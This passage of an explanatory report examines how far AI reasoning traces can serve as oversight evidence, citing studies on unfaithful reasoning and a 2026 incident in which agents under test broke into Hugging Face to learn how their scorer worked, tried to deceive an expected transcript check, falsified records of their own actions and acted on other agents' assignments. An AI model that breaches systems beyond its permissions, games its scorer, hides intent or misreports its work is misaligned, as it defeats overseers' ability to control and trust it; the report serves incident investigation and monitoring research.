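No single test catches all three. The results can also vary with the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. If a model that writes edits behaved the same way, its reasoning might omit the clue that led it to a higher score.

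Written reasoning is less dependable as evidence in the newest models. Davies and Bearman report that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning. Astra could also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and had more control over what it wrote than earlier OpenAI models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained legible. Anthropic's tests still found some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. These findings come mostly from the developers' own tests, which differ too much to compare the companies fairly.

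Even faithful reasoning helps only if the reader can judge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had language models look for security flaws in code. A jury of three other language models classified each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. For one model, the jury was right in 42 per cent of cases, while always choosing the most common verdict would have been right in 53 per cent. Across three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

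The jury was at least partly at fault, since two people who judged the same material agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either of them. So a model reviewing the edits might approve edit 47 even if the reasoning behind the edit openly stated that hard braking is no longer penalized.

In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly detected when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well. The monitor's success is therefore not evidence that the model's reasoning was faithful, or even that reading it had helped the monitor.

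### Inferring motives from 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had done and why. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

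According to METR, the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Language models labelled the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
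| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several labels, so the small difference between 97 and 89 is weak evidence. When an analysis model assigned each agent one main reason, that reason was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other attempts for about 30. This supports METR's conclusion, but METR had no time to check the labels closely and notes that these two motives were often hard to separate.

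The agents' reasoning also revealed that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Their actions and the scorer's code would not have shown this. The agents went to great lengths to deceive the expected check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on. A system that edits a vehicle might likewise act on a mistaken belief about its evaluator, and an auditor who knew only the evaluator's real code could then find the system's edits baffling.

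Some actions were evidence for the agents' stated motives. For instance, several agents ran experiments that could ruin their own results but would give the others useful information. That is better explained by their stated wish to help other agents than by a wish to raise their own scores. But an OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, so they may simply have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Their conduct, like that of the vehicle that drove through the market, fits more than one account of what the system was pursuing.

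In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed more skilful changes. The agents did little to disguise their written reasoning, which METR suggests may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. If so, a manufacturer that wanted to keep such evidence useful should not let a vehicle's evaluator reward or punish the model's written reasoning. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour.

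Another weakness was that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, to do much of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). The model made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no instance of it lying but was not confident that it would have detected one. An auditor would do better to use a model unrelated to the one that wrote the vehicle's edits, and to check a random sample of its findings by hand.

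The researchers also could not run new tests on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so they couldn't check whether the agents would have acted differently if someone had told them how the scorer really worked. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR writes that no important removal went unmentioned.

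The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's earlier proposal that investigations of serious incidents should establish which motives drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The August investigation addressed the motives, but their origin in training was outside its scope. To trace a harmful edit to its origin in training, a vehicle's auditor would need a working copy of the model that wrote the edit and the records of how that model was trained.
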